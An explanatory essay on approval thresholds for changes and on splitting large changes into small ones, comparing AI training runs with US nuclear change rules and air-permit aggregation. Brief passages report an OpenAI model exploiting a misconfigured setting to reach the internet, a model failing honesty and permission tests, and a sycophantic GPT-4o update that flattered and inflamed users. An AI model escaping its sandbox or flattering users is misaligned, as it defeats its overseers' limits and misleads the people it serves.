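# Approval thresholds for changes to AI training runs and safety evaluations

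## How approval thresholds for changes work, and what splitting does to them

An approval for a risky activity usually covers the activity as its operator described it beforehand. Plans change, so most approval schemes also let small changes go ahead and require a new approval for larger ones. Regulators have used such rules for decades on nuclear plants, factory emissions, public contracts, medical devices and clinical trials. AI developers and lawmakers have begun to write them for training AI models and for testing whether they are safe. The rules share a weakness, which is that an operator can split a large change into several small ones, each below the threshold for a new approval.

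Developers train large AI models in stages. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous dataset through a network and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the data well. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order as fine-tuning on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and each update makes highly rated responses more likely. The program that rates the responses is called a grader.

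The usual measure of training compute is FLOP, the number of floating-point operations the chips perform. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, compares this count to the distance a car has travelled, rather than its speed. Estimates of "training compute" typically cover only the final pre-training run and leave out post-training.

Evaluations are tests such as benchmarking, where a model answers a fixed set of questions and gets a score, and red-teaming, where people or programs look for flaws. An evaluation protocol specifies in writing a test's tasks, tools, limits on time or text, number of attempts and scoring. Doubling the number of attempts changes what the score means, so a protocol needs a rule for changes, just as a training run does.

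Suppose a reviewer has approved a training run with a stated dataset, 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, an RL stage of fixed length with named graders, and a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) without internet access. A month in, the team has more data than it planned for. The model is still improving under RL, and the engineers want two more weeks. One grader turns out to reward answers that merely look correct, so somebody writes a new one. Some tasks would go better if the model had a web browser. These are all ordinary engineering requests, but they raise the question of whether this is still the run the reviewer approved.

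### The parts of a scheme

Whether a change needs approval depends first on the baseline, the version it is compared with. For a training run, the baseline starts as a written description. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists what a company could include: start and end dates, expected FLOP, the pre-training data, the expected level of capability, and how the company will monitor the run. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an agency that would approve frontier AI training and check each run against the approved scale, data and operations. The agency could also pause a run if the model turned out much more capable than forecast, even if the developer had changed nothing.

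In practice, it can be unclear which baseline a change should be measured against. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal on a case from September 2026. OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly on tests of honesty and of staying within its permissions, but hopes to put the same base model through further RL. This could count as a continuation of the old run or the start of a new one, and counting FLOP doesn't settle which.

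A scheme also needs a way to measure changes, such as by cost, compute, scope or expected effect. Cost and compute are easy to count. Developers can estimate compute before training, and outsiders can verify it afterwards, whereas *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that nobody can yet determine capabilities reliably until the model exists. Scope sorts changes by category, so a new data source or intended purpose might need review whatever it costs. A table in *Update Opacity* (2026) sorts changes to high-risk AI systems under EU law roughly in this way. Reviewers care most about expected effect. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, rates capability thresholds as closer to the hazard than compute and easier to measure than quantified risk, though they can miss how people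 will use a system. In general, measures closer to the harm are harder to apply before a change is made.

Once a measure and a threshold are set, someone has to decide whether each change exceeds the threshold, and that person often works for the organisation that wants the change. In the interviews behind *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (2024), a participant whose company was working on AI described colleagues who feared that the regulator would demand expensive work. People with that fear have a reason to classify changes as small. The decision is hard even for someone who makes it honestly. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that a change's significance depends on how it affects what the system has authority to do, so the same update can matter in one setting and not in another.

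An approval scheme probably depends on its record of changes, because a change that is not logged cannot be counted towards a cumulative total. Lab Manager's *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs* points out that traditional change logs capture the code and version number, and that retraining can alter a model's behaviour without changing either.

A change above the threshold does not always need a full new approval. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, suggests targeted re-testing for minor changes and renewed evaluation of the whole system when a change affects physical authority or core behaviour. By contrast, under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system produces a new system that needs a new assessment, according to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026). A developer can also hold back the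 large change. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped its largest planned RL run in August 2026 while smaller-scale training continued, to gather evidence about safety. That is sensible, but it leaves open how many smaller runs would amount to the large one.

### Why small changes are exempt

The main reason is volume. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), drawing on a post by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, reports that thousands of researchers build, modify and test training environments. If each researcher made one change per week, a review panel would face thousands of cases, too many to read properly.

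Review also delays repairs. In the example above, the new grader fixes a fault, so training continues with the faulty one until the change is approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates a diagnostic classifier whose manufacturer keeps proposing new versions, which improve for fifteen rounds and then alternately worsen and improve. Approving none of them left sensitivity (the share of sick patients the device flags) at about 0.70. Policies that tested each proposal against the latest approved version, or against all earlier ones, finished at about 0.80.

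### The arithmetic of splitting

A per-change rule compares each change with the threshold on its own. Write *t* for the threshold as a fraction, and *G* for the total growth the developer wants. If the rule measures each change against the latest version, *n* changes of the largest permitted size multiply the run by $(1+t)^n$. The developer needs this to reach $1+G$, so

$$n = \frac{\ln(1+G)}{\ln(1+t)}$$

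rounded up to a whole number. At a threshold of 10%, doubling the run (*G* = 1) gives 7.27, so it takes eight changes.

| Threshold per change | Changes needed to grow by half | To double | To grow tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 9 | 15 | 48 |
| 10% | 5 | 8 | 25 |
| 20% | 3 | 4 | 13 |

Halving the per-change threshold only doubles, roughly, the number of steps needed to split a large change into pieces that fall below it. A regulator who responds to splitting by lowering the threshold gets more paperwork and stops only those unwilling to do the extra work.

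A cumulative rule adds up all changes since the last full approval and compares the total with the threshold. Five successive changes of 9% each pass a 10% per-change rule and leave the run at 1.09^5 = 1.54 times its approved size. Under a cumulative rule, the developer has to request approval at the second change, which brings the run to 1.19 times its approved size. The rule has to total the changes as well as measure them against the approved run, because ten additions that are each 10% of the approved run double its size if each is judged alone.

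Feng and colleagues show the same mechanism with quality instead of size. Their rule accepted a new version if it fell no more than five percentage points short on either sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients the device clears) and improved on at least one of them. They proposed versions that were each 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. When the rule compared each proposal with the latest approved version, both measures fell from about 79% to about 72%, a larger drop than the five-point margin allowed for a single change. When it compared each proposal with the first approved version, both stayed at about 78%. They call this decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. They designed the simulation to produce the decline, so it shows that bio-creep can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

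The first-version baseline fails in the other simulation, where the proposals improve before they start to swing. By then the device was much better than the original, so a new version could lose most of the gains and still pass. The rule let through about 43 versions, counting the original, and finished at 75% on both measures, against 80% for the rule that used the latest version. Policies that required a candidate to pass a comparison with every earlier approved version avoided both failures. For training runs, this suggests using the approved baseline when the approval caps a quantity, such as compute. If the approval protects a quality that shouldn't fall, such as how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests, the rule should also compare the change with the best version so far.

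### What a cumulative rule catches

Four different things can carry a developer past a threshold without a new approval, and people tend to run them together.

Deliberate splitting is the plainest case. A team plans a 54% extension, knows the threshold is 10%, and files five changes, each below the threshold. Courts have seen the same practice in environmental review. In a decision available on FindLaw, a New York court gave two reasons for disfavouring it: the parts may each look minor or escape review altogether, and approving an early part may in practice decide the fate of a later one. The problem with a ban on splitting is that someone has to decide which parts belong together. IEMA's *Case law when two developments constitute a single project* describes an English case about a relief road and a housing development. The Court of Appeal accepted that nobody may split one project to get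 below the threshold, but still let the planning authority treat these two connected developments as separate projects. A cumulative rule avoids that argument because it adds up the changes whether or not they belong together.

Changes can add up to the same total without anyone planning it, as when extra data arrives in March and a longer RL stage seems worthwhile in April, each for a good reason. A cumulative rule treats this drift the same way as deliberate splitting because it requires no finding about intent. This is arguably the rule's greatest merit, since proving what a team intended is slow and the run continues in the meantime.

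Adding up the FLOP of changes, even correctly, does not catch those that use little compute but have large effects. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that many post-training methods raise capability as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase, while using far less compute. Giving a model access to tools takes even less. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) commits the company to frontier training with no live internet access, and adding a browser would undo that with almost no compute. A misconfigured setting can also open up internet access, and it uses no compute. InfoCom reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model exploited such a setting to reach the internet, after which the company suspended training work for the rest of the month.

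In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The model began to validate users' doubts and fuel their anger, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update within days. It had tested the combined model before launch, but none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Adding up changes helps only if the measure used captures what goes wrong. For changes that use few resources, the better remedy is to list the kinds of change, such as new reward signals or new network access, that need approval at any size.

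Moving work to another legal entity also gets around a cumulative threshold. The rule keeps a separate total for each approval holder, so a subsidiary or contractor that does the extra training starts at zero. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes a similar tactic, in which a customer spreads a training run over several cloud companies so that none of them can see the total, and compares it to "structuring" in finance, where people break up payments to stay below a reporting limit. The remedy is to define which entities' work is added together, or to keep a total for the model's weights that carries over when they move between companies.

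A cumulative rule prevents splitting and drift only as long as the running total is not reset. Suppose the total returns to zero every quarter and the version then in use becomes the new baseline. A developer who makes one 9% increase per quarter never crosses the 10% threshold, but after a year the total size is 1.41 times what was approved. The developer could also make one 9% increase on the last day of a quarter and another the next morning, for a combined increase of 19%.

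Resets are useful, though, because a counter that never returns to zero eventually sends every trivial change to review. Feng and colleagues found a similar problem with their own policies, which allow a fixed amount of risk of wrong approvals within a time window. With an endless window, the policy uses up this allowance, never recovers it, and loses the power to approve good changes. A very short window permits bad behaviour over the long run. They suggest that experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between. The same idea works for a training run if the counter returns to zero only after a reviewer has examined the whole accumulated difference from the last approved baseline. If the reviewer looks only at the change that crossed the threshold, the counter resets without anyone having looked at the rest.

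## Nuclear plants: changes made without a licence amendment

Since 1962, the regulation 10 CFR 50.59 has governed changes to American nuclear plants. To get an operating licence, a company submits a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and its procedures and includes calculations of how the plant would respond to a list of accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on that report when it grants the licence. The regulation lets the company alter the plant or its procedures without prior approval unless the alteration meets any of eight criteria. If it does, the company has to apply for a licence amendment, and members of the public can ask for a hearing.

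Until 1999, the criteria as written required approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased" by any amount. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says in its *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000) that companies spent heavily on applications for insignificant changes and dropped some beneficial ones to avoid applying. The NRC then rewrote the rule to allow "minimal" increases. In the notice announcing the new text, *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), it explained that it had sorted accidents only into broad classes of frequency when it licensed the plants, so a slight shift would not have changed its decision. The dose limits were also conservative.

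### From screening to report

The company's engineers first determine that a change is safe, then whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must review it before they go ahead. They check whether a more specific regulation covers the change, as one does for security plans, and whether the change would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. Any change to those limits needs a licence amendment.

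The next step is screening. The current text of eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* defines an alteration as a change only if it affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. The NRC gives the example of a pump's bearings. The safety report may not mention them, but it does describe what the pump has to do, so fitting new bearings counts as a change if it affects the pump's performance. Alterations that don't meet this definition need no further evaluation.

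The company evaluates everything else against the eight criteria. It needs an amendment if the change would:

1. make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely;
3. raise the radiation dose from an accident more than minimally;
4. raise the radiation dose from an equipment malfunction more than minimally;
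5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding of the fuel or the containment building;
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the safety report describes.

Criterion 7 sets a fixed limit, and a company can use up a good deal of the margin beneath it. In one of the NRC's examples, a safety report lists the flow from backup pumps as 700 gallons of water a minute, but a test shows that they now deliver only 500. The company repeats its analysis with the same method and finds that 500 is enough to keep the barriers within their limits. It may then leave the pumps as they are and change the figure in the report to 500, which becomes the starting point for later changes.

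For each change that reaches the evaluation stage, the company keeps a written explanation of why the change needed no amendment. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of these changes with a summary of each evaluation. It must keep the records of changes to the plant itself until the licence ends. These duties do not cover changes that the company screened out, so a running total based on the reports would omit them.

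### The 10% dose test

The rule does not define "minimal". The numbers come from the NRC's notice and the industry's guidance, NEI 96-07, which the NRC endorsed in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000). The figures below are from the Nuclear Energy Institute's final draft of February 2000.

An increase in an accident dose is minimal if it is no more than 10% of the margin between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit, and the new dose stays within any lower guideline that the NRC's review manual sets for that accident. Suppose the calculated thyroid dose from a fuel-handling accident is 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) for someone at the edge of the plant's exclusion area. The limit is 300 rem, which leaves a margin of 275 rem, so one change may add up to 27.5 rem. A change that raises the dose from 25 to 65 rem needs approval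 because it adds 40 rem, even though the result is below the 75 rem guideline for this accident.

The NRC gives that change as an example of one that fails, but it would pass if the company could split it in two. The first change raises the dose from 25 to 52.5 rem. That leaves a margin of 247.5 rem, so the second change may add up to 24.75 rem, and it needs only 12.5 to reach 65. The second change is measured from the new dose because the rule treats changes made since the last update as part of the safety report. Whether a company could split the change this way depends on the engineering, since half of a new ventilation system may be useless.

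If every change uses its full allowance, the margin shrinks by a tenth each time. With a limit *L* and a starting dose $D_0$, the dose after *n* changes is

$$D_n = L - 0.9^n (L - D_0)$$

Ten changes leave 35% of the original margin, and 22 leave about 10%. The dose never reaches the limit, because each change uses only a fraction of the remaining margin. This is an improvement on a rule that lets a quantity grow by 10% of its current size each time, because under that rule the steps get larger and the total has no limit.

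The test is also strictest when a plant is closest to the limit. In another of the NRC's examples, a change to the control room's ventilation raises the operators' dose after an accident from 4 to 4.5 rem, against a limit of 5. The allowance is 0.1 rem, so the change needs approval. A company that tried to avoid approval by splitting the increase would need seven changes, because the allowance shrinks as the dose approaches the limit.

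Where the NRC has set a lower guideline, the guideline usually restricts a series of changes more than the percentage does. A plant that starts at 50 rem for the fuel-handling accident reaches the 75-rem guideline after one change of the largest size the percentage allows. For an accident with the same limit but no guideline, ten such changes could raise the dose from 50 to 213 rem without approval.

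For plants that already exceed a guideline, the Institute defines a minimal increase as 0.1 rem or less, an amount the NRC regards as within the error of the calculation. A change from 77 to 77.1 rem counts as minimal, but a single change from 77 to 77.2 doesn't. Read literally, the definition would also allow a second change from 77.1 to 77.2, and each later change could add another 0.1 rem.

Companies can judge accident frequency and equipment failure qualitatively, and usually do. If they calculate them, the guidance offers numerical tests, and these compound when a company repeats them:

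| Quantity | Largest increase that counts as minimal | After ten changes of that size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accident dose | 10% of the remaining margin, within any guideline | 35% of the margin left, if no guideline stops the series |
| Accident frequency | 10% of the frequency before the change | 2.6 times the original |
| Likelihood of a malfunction | Double | 1,024 times the original |

The last figure is theoretical, because a change would breach other requirements long before reaching it. The plant still has to meet its design standards, and any loss of redundancy needs approval. The Institute warns that doubling the failure rate of a whole safety system would probably raise the frequency of some accident by more than 10%, which is a separate ground for an amendment. Each accident also has to stay in its original frequency class, though the classes are wide. Rare accidents are exempt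 from the 10% limit if their calculated frequency stays below $10^{-6}$ or a threshold specific to the plant.

### Cumulative effects in the 1999 rulemaking

The NRC knew that minimal increases could add up. Its draft rule of October 1998 would have required companies to describe, whenever they updated the safety report, how each change affected the probability and consequences of accidents and the margins of safety. The staff could then have tracked the cumulative effect, but the draft rule set no limit on it.

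Many companies objected that the proposed duty was burdensome, and unnecessary when each increase was minimal. They also feared having to quantify increases that their engineers had judged only qualitatively. The NRC agreed that the burden was not justified and dropped the proposal. Companies still have to keep the safety report accurate, so its current dose figures can be compared with the original ones. Accident frequency and the likelihood of malfunctions often have no figures to compare. An engineer who finds "no clear trend" towards an increase can record that there was no increase, and such findings can't be added together to measure the combined effect of many changes.

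In a 1999 letter to the NRC's chairman, *Proposed Final Rule*, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote that the 10% figure lacked sufficient justification. The committee asked the NRC to explain how it would keep frequent use of the test from eroding margins. But some members thought the guideline values gave enough protection, and some thought the worry about 10% was overwrought.

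One member, Graham Wallis, added his own comments. He wrote that repeated 10% cuts eventually reduce a margin to effectively zero, and suggested that the NRC might say openly that the rule lets plants approach the limits at a manageable rate. He thought that might be the right policy, but said it was a different idea from minimal change. He also noted that the margins existed because predictions were uncertain, and that he knew of no argument that the uncertainty had fallen. This seems to me the most serious objection in the record, because an allowance that shrinks with the margin limits how fast a plant uses the margin but doesn't show that the plant can do without it.

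The moving baseline also helps preserve safety improvements, though some companies complained about this effect. If a plant cuts a calculated dose, later increases start from the lower figure. A plant that goes from 50 rem to 20, against a limit of 300, may add only 28 rem in its next change, so it cannot return to 50 in one step without approval.

When companies wanted to evaluate connected changes as a group, the NRC worried that a benefit from one change could hide the harm from another. Evaluating each change separately prevents this, but it also makes it easier to split a change into parts that each fall below the approval threshold.

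A common unit of risk would make changes easier to add up. Some commenters on the 1998 draft asked to use figures from probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. The NRC declined because 10 CFR 50.59 deals with the accidents a plant was designed for, while those figures also covered more severe ones. It has since moved some way towards the idea. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that the NRC, in a guide effective from 11 June 2026, endorses another Institute document, NEI 22-05, as an acceptable alternative to the rule's criteria, subject to clarifications. The guide did not change the rule itself, which was last amended in December 2024 according to the text in force in July 2026.

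### Changing the calculation instead of the plant

All these tests compare calculated results, so a company could pass them by changing the calculation. The NRC described how a company might revise its analysis so that the plant appears to have more margin, update the safety report, and later make a physical change that fits within the new margin but would have failed under the old analysis. Criterion 8 exists to stop this. The same problem arises in AI evaluations, where a small revision to the test can change the score.

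Changing any element of a method counts as a departure from it, unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same". Conservative results are closer to the limit, so a company needs approval only if the change makes the plant look better. Results are essentially the same if they differ by no more than the analysis's normal margin of error. A company may also switch, without approval, to a different method that the NRC has already approved for the same use.

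In one of the NRC's examples, a company's safety report assumes a damping value of 0.5% for pipes in an earthquake, and the company wants to assume 2%. The pipes don't change, but the calculated stresses fall, so the company needs approval. Another company needs approval because it wants to stop allowing for the uncertainty of certain instruments. If it installed a different instrument with a smaller uncertainty, it could use the new figure without approval under this criterion, because the figure is an input that describes the plant. The other seven criteria would still apply.

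The advisory committee feared that this criterion would permit no change and recommended allowing a "minimal departure". The NRC kept the stricter wording, with an exception for results that are essentially the same. This was probably wise, because a company with a 10% allowance for changes to the plant and another for changes to the method could use both at once, and the change in method would make it hard to measure the effect of the change to the plant.

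### San Onofre

The best-known dispute over the rule concerned the San Onofre plant in southern California. Its operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators of both working reactors between 2009 and 2011. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water around them, so the tube walls help contain radioactive material. The new generators, built by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had more tubes than the old ones and different supports. Edison concluded under 10 CFR 50.59 that the new design did not need a licence amendment.

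On 31 January 2012 a tube leaked in one of the new generators, which had been in service for about a year. The tubes had been vibrating against each other and wearing away. Neither reactor ran again, and Edison announced in June 2013 that it would close the plant permanently.

An NRC inspection team found that Mitsubishi's computer model had underestimated the speed of the steam and water flowing around the tubes. Edison had also used different structural-analysis programs from those in its safety report. The team accepted most of Edison's evaluation under the rule but left criterion 8 open, because it was not satisfied that Edison had properly addressed whether the change of programs was a departure from the method.

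In 2014 the NRC's Inspector General, whose office investigates the agency, found that NRC inspectors had missed an opportunity to identify weaknesses in Edison's evaluation when they examined it in 2009. The Inspector General also found no assurance that the NRC had been right to conclude that Edison needed no licence amendment.

Edison replaced whole generators rather than splitting the work into smaller changes. Under the rule, Edison itself first decided whether so large a change met any of the criteria. A rule that counted changes cumulatively would not have affected that decision.

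Critics of the plant, including the environmental group Friends of the Earth, argued that a full licence review would have exposed the fault because reviewers would have asked about each difference from the old design and outside experts could have challenged the answers at a hearing. The counterargument is that the fault lay in the model of the flow, while the disputed change of method concerned structural programs. An amendment sought over that change could have led reviewers to check the wrong calculation, and they would have approved the design if they had accepted Mitsubishi's flow figures. A full review would probably have improved the chances of catching the fault, but reviewers would have had to question a calculation that the manufacturer and the operator both trusted.

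## Air pollution permits: when several small projects count as one

The nuclear rule mostly treats changes one at a time, but American air regulators have argued for more than thirty years about when to treat several changes as one. Under New Source Review, a part of the Clean Air Act, a company needs a "major" permit before it builds a large new source of air pollution or changes an existing one in a way that adds a lot of pollution. The company must then meet emission limits based on the best available control technology, or stricter limits where the air already fails national standards. Smaller projects may need only a "minor" permit, usually from a state agency, and states have much more freedom to decide what that involves.

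### The two-step test

According to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018), a change to a plant that already counts as a major source needs a major permit only if it meets two conditions. The change by itself must raise emissions of some pollutant by a "significant" amount, and the plant's net emissions must also rise significantly once the company counts its other increases and decreases over a five-year period. The regulations set a separate threshold for each pollutant. For volatile organic compounds (VOCs), the vapours that paints and solvents give off, EPA (1987) used 40 tons a year in a letter about new coating equipment at a 3M site.

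Suppose a large plant adds three coating lines in a year, each of which will emit 15 tons of VOCs. If they count as separate projects, none needs a major permit because each is well under 40 tons. Together they add 45 tons, which meets the first condition. The company then calculates the net increase across the whole plant. If it shut an old dryer two years ago and can claim credit for the 10-ton reduction, the net increase is 35 tons, and it still needs no major permit.

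The second condition adds up five years of changes, but a project needs review only if it meets both conditions. The five-year total can therefore exempt a project that is already large enough for review, but it can't trigger review of a small one. A plant could add a 15-ton line every six months without the total ever being considered, because each line would be too small to meet the first condition.

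Whether several small changes need review therefore depends on what counts as a "project". The regulations define a project only as a physical change to the plant or a change in how it operates. EPA lets the company decide what its project includes, as long as the company doesn't split a single project to avoid review.

### 3M's twelve permits

The best-known case on splitting concerns 3M's research centre in Maplewood, Minnesota. In 1987, 3M and EPA discussed, among other issues, how to write a permit that would keep a pilot coating machine out of major review. A few years later, the centre received twelve minor permits in 18 months and applied for several more. Four permits it received between October 1991 and March 1992 together allowed an extra 119.2 tons of VOCs a year, about three times the threshold.

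3M replied that independent divisions had funded the projects and that each project was viable without the others. Minnesota's regulator accepted that the divisions were following their own research schedules. John Rasnic of EPA's compliance office addressed the case in a 1993 memorandum, *Applicability of New Source Review Circumvention Guidance to 3M*. He conceded that the evidence arguably supported the company but still thought the state might have issued the wrong permits. He wrote that the law treats the plant as one facility and that 3M should not benefit from having no plant-wide plan. Because a research centre can expect to make a certain number of changes each year, he wanted to add up the net emissions increases in each "planning period", whatever the company had intended.

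He also listed evidence that a company is evading review:

- several applications for minor permits within a short time, especially for the same process;
- loan or bond documents that treat the projects as one, or a project that would not pay without the others;
- reports to shareholders or regulators that forecast more output than the permits allow;
- statements by the company's own representatives about its plans;
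- EPA's own judgement that sensible managers would have planned the projects together.

Much of this evidence comes from documents a company writes for banks and investors. The company wants those readers to see the whole plan, so these documents are probably a better guide to it than the permit applications.

Rasnic also dealt with a trick involving a single permit. A company accepts a limit on its operations that keeps emissions below the threshold, builds the plant, and then asks the regulator to lift the limit. EPA regards such a permit as void from the start if the company never meant to stay within the limit. Even if the company accepted the limit in good faith, asking to relax it triggers major review if the plant would be major without it, so the company can't use a small approval as the baseline for a large one.

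The memorandum imposed no penalty on 3M. It suggested that the company and the state agree on a cap for the whole plant, which 3M could raise only through major review. EPA had recently helped develop such a permit for another 3M plant in St. Paul.

Like a cumulative rule, Rasnic's approach catches gradual drift as well as deliberate splitting. But he left the planning period vague, giving one year or 18 months only as examples. He also relied on the plant's "overall basic purpose" to connect its projects. EPA later worried that this reasoning could connect almost any two investments, since both help the company make a profit.

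### The "substantially related" test

For years, EPA's policy was spread across letters and memoranda about individual plants. EPA's *Project Aggregation* page lists some of them, including a 2005 review of "Splitting of Projects" at the Southwire Company. In 2006 the agency proposed a general rule that would count changes as one project if they depended on each other to be technically or economically viable. Many commenters found this too rigid. An electricity company objected that no simple test of economic dependence would work because the processes at most plants are at least somewhat interrelated.

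EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2009) dropped the proposed text and reinterpreted the existing rule. A company should now combine changes that are "substantially related". Changes meet this test if they have an apparent technical or economic connection, or if one could operate alone but would lose much of its benefit without the other. Joint planning, close timing and connected equipment suggest a substantial relationship, but none is conclusive.

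EPA used the example of a car factory, where projects do not count as one just because they all help to make cars. If the factory expands its painting line and installs a larger oven to dry the extra parts, the emissions count together. If it also fits its boiler with a heat exchanger to drive a steam pump elsewhere, that change is probably separate, even though the boiler warms the air around the painting line.

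Timing alone doesn't make projects count as one either. Factories often do unrelated work during the same scheduled shutdown because it's cheaper, so EPA refused to presume that simultaneous changes are one project. It did presume that changes three or more years apart are separate. EPA measures the gap from one minor permit to the next, or between the starts of construction if there is no permit. A regulator can rebut the presumption with evidence of a phased plan, such as related upgrades a company has scheduled for 2009 and 2013.

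Applied to three changes of 15 tons each, the two approaches would probably give these results:

| The three changes | 1993 memorandum | 2009 test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A coating line, its oven and its storage tank, within a year | One project | One project |
| Three unrelated research lines, within a year | One project | Separate |
| The line, oven and tank at four-year intervals, with no sign of a common plan | Separate | Separate |
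| The same, with a capital plan that covers all three | One project | One project |

As the second row shows, since 2009 EPA's test no longer adds unrelated changes together, even though they pollute as much as related ones. The third row shows how a company can avoid review by spreading out its upgrades. To support the three-year period, EPA cited a comment that electricity companies schedule major turbine shutdowns every four to five years. That suggests three years is long enough to separate one round of work from the next. But it also means that a company that upgrades one component at each shutdown benefits from the presumption every time, unless somebody discovers that the upgrades were planned together.

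### Objections to the 2009 test

Some commenters wanted the three-year presumption against joining projects to be absolute, so that a company could be sure an old project would not be counted with a new one. EPA refused because companies often carry out large modifications in phases over several years. Other commenters wanted a matching rule that automatically joined projects separated by less than some minimum interval. EPA rejected that too, because it would join unrelated projects.

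The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, petitioned against the test two weeks after EPA published it. NRDC's main legal argument relied on the statute, which covers "any physical change" that increases emissions. In *New York v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court had held that the agency must apply the review to any emissions-increasing activity that fits an ordinary meaning of those words. NRDC argued that a group of changes could fit such a meaning even if they were not substantially related. It also said EPA had shown no need for a new policy.

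EPA suspended the test and in 2010 proposed to revoke it, agreeing with much of the petition and calling the evidence of confusion under the old policy only anecdotal. In 2018 it reversed itself and put the test into effect, almost ten years after announcing it. It argued that anecdotes are still evidence, and that NRDC had given no example of unrelated changes that amounted to a single physical change.

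That reply deals with the legal argument better than with the environmental one, which doesn't depend on calling the changes a single project. EPA's case for greater clarity is also fairly modest, since the agency expected the test to change few decisions and admitted that grey areas would remain. State and local agencies issue the vast majority of major permits, and those with approved programmes can keep their own interpretations, so a company with plants in two states could get different answers about identical pairs of projects.

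### Recent changes to the rules

In early 2026, EPA's *Final Action Project Aggregation* page still presented the 2018 decision as the agency's position. Several related changes have made the boundaries of a project matter more.

On 28 July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a 2020 rule that lets companies subtract emission decreases when they test a project against the first condition. If a new line adds 55 tons and the company retires an old one that emitted 20, the project now counts as 35 tons and is not tested against the second condition. In *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy*, Guillén (2026) reports that industry blamed the earlier rules for making upgrades too expensive, while environmental groups called the change a loophole for large polluters.

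This creates the opposite risk to splitting, because a company could group unrelated changes so that a decrease hides an increase. The NRC had the same worry about nuclear plants. EPA acknowledged in 2018 that companies could group changes artificially, but thought this a less obvious danger and said the approach might encourage them to find reductions. According to National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026), the court left room for opponents to contest particular cases in which the decrease is not "substantially contemporaneous" with the increase.

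Other changes reduce outside checks on a company's figures. In September 2025 EPA went back to a policy of generally not "second-guessing" a company's own forecast of its emissions after a change. A rule EPA published in September 2026 also limits challenges when a plant's general operating permit comes up for review. If the public had a chance to comment on a construction permit and challenge it in court, nobody can use the operating permit to reopen the question of whether the project needed major review. This makes splitting harder to challenge, because the pattern may show only after the third or fourth permit. Minor permits that a state issued without those opportunities remain open to challenge.

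### Data centres in Texas

The newest disputes involve power plants for AI data centres. Simon (2026), in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*, reports that Texas let some data centres begin with minor permits, avoiding the public notice and environmental studies that a major permit requires. TechRadar's *AI data centers in Texas are using a permit*, drawing on the same investigation, reports that at least 38 data centres have obtained minor permits for on-site power since 2024, covering more than 2,100 diesel generators. At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, the developers started with minor permits, built 10 gas turbines and 62 generators, and then sought approval for another 41 turbines and 18 generators.

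More than half of the 38 estimated their nitrogen oxide emissions just below a threshold for stricter review. One estimate was 249.1 tons a year against a threshold of 250, and another site received permission to emit 99.8 tons where the threshold was 100. These thresholds apply to new sources rather than to changes. The figures suggest that some companies split larger projects, but they don't prove it, because a company may lawfully design a project to stay below a threshold.

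In July 2026 three environmental groups gave notice that they would sue over two data centre campuses in San Antonio. Mondaq's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated Or Unchallenged* (2026) says the groups accuse the developers of splitting two gas power plants and 151 diesel generators among several minor permits. The groups want the data centres and power plants to count as a single source. Law360's *AI Data Centers Accused Of Skirting Enviro Permits In Texas* reports that two groups have sued the developers Vantage and VoltaGrid in federal court, in what appears to be the same dispute. The allegations remain unproven.

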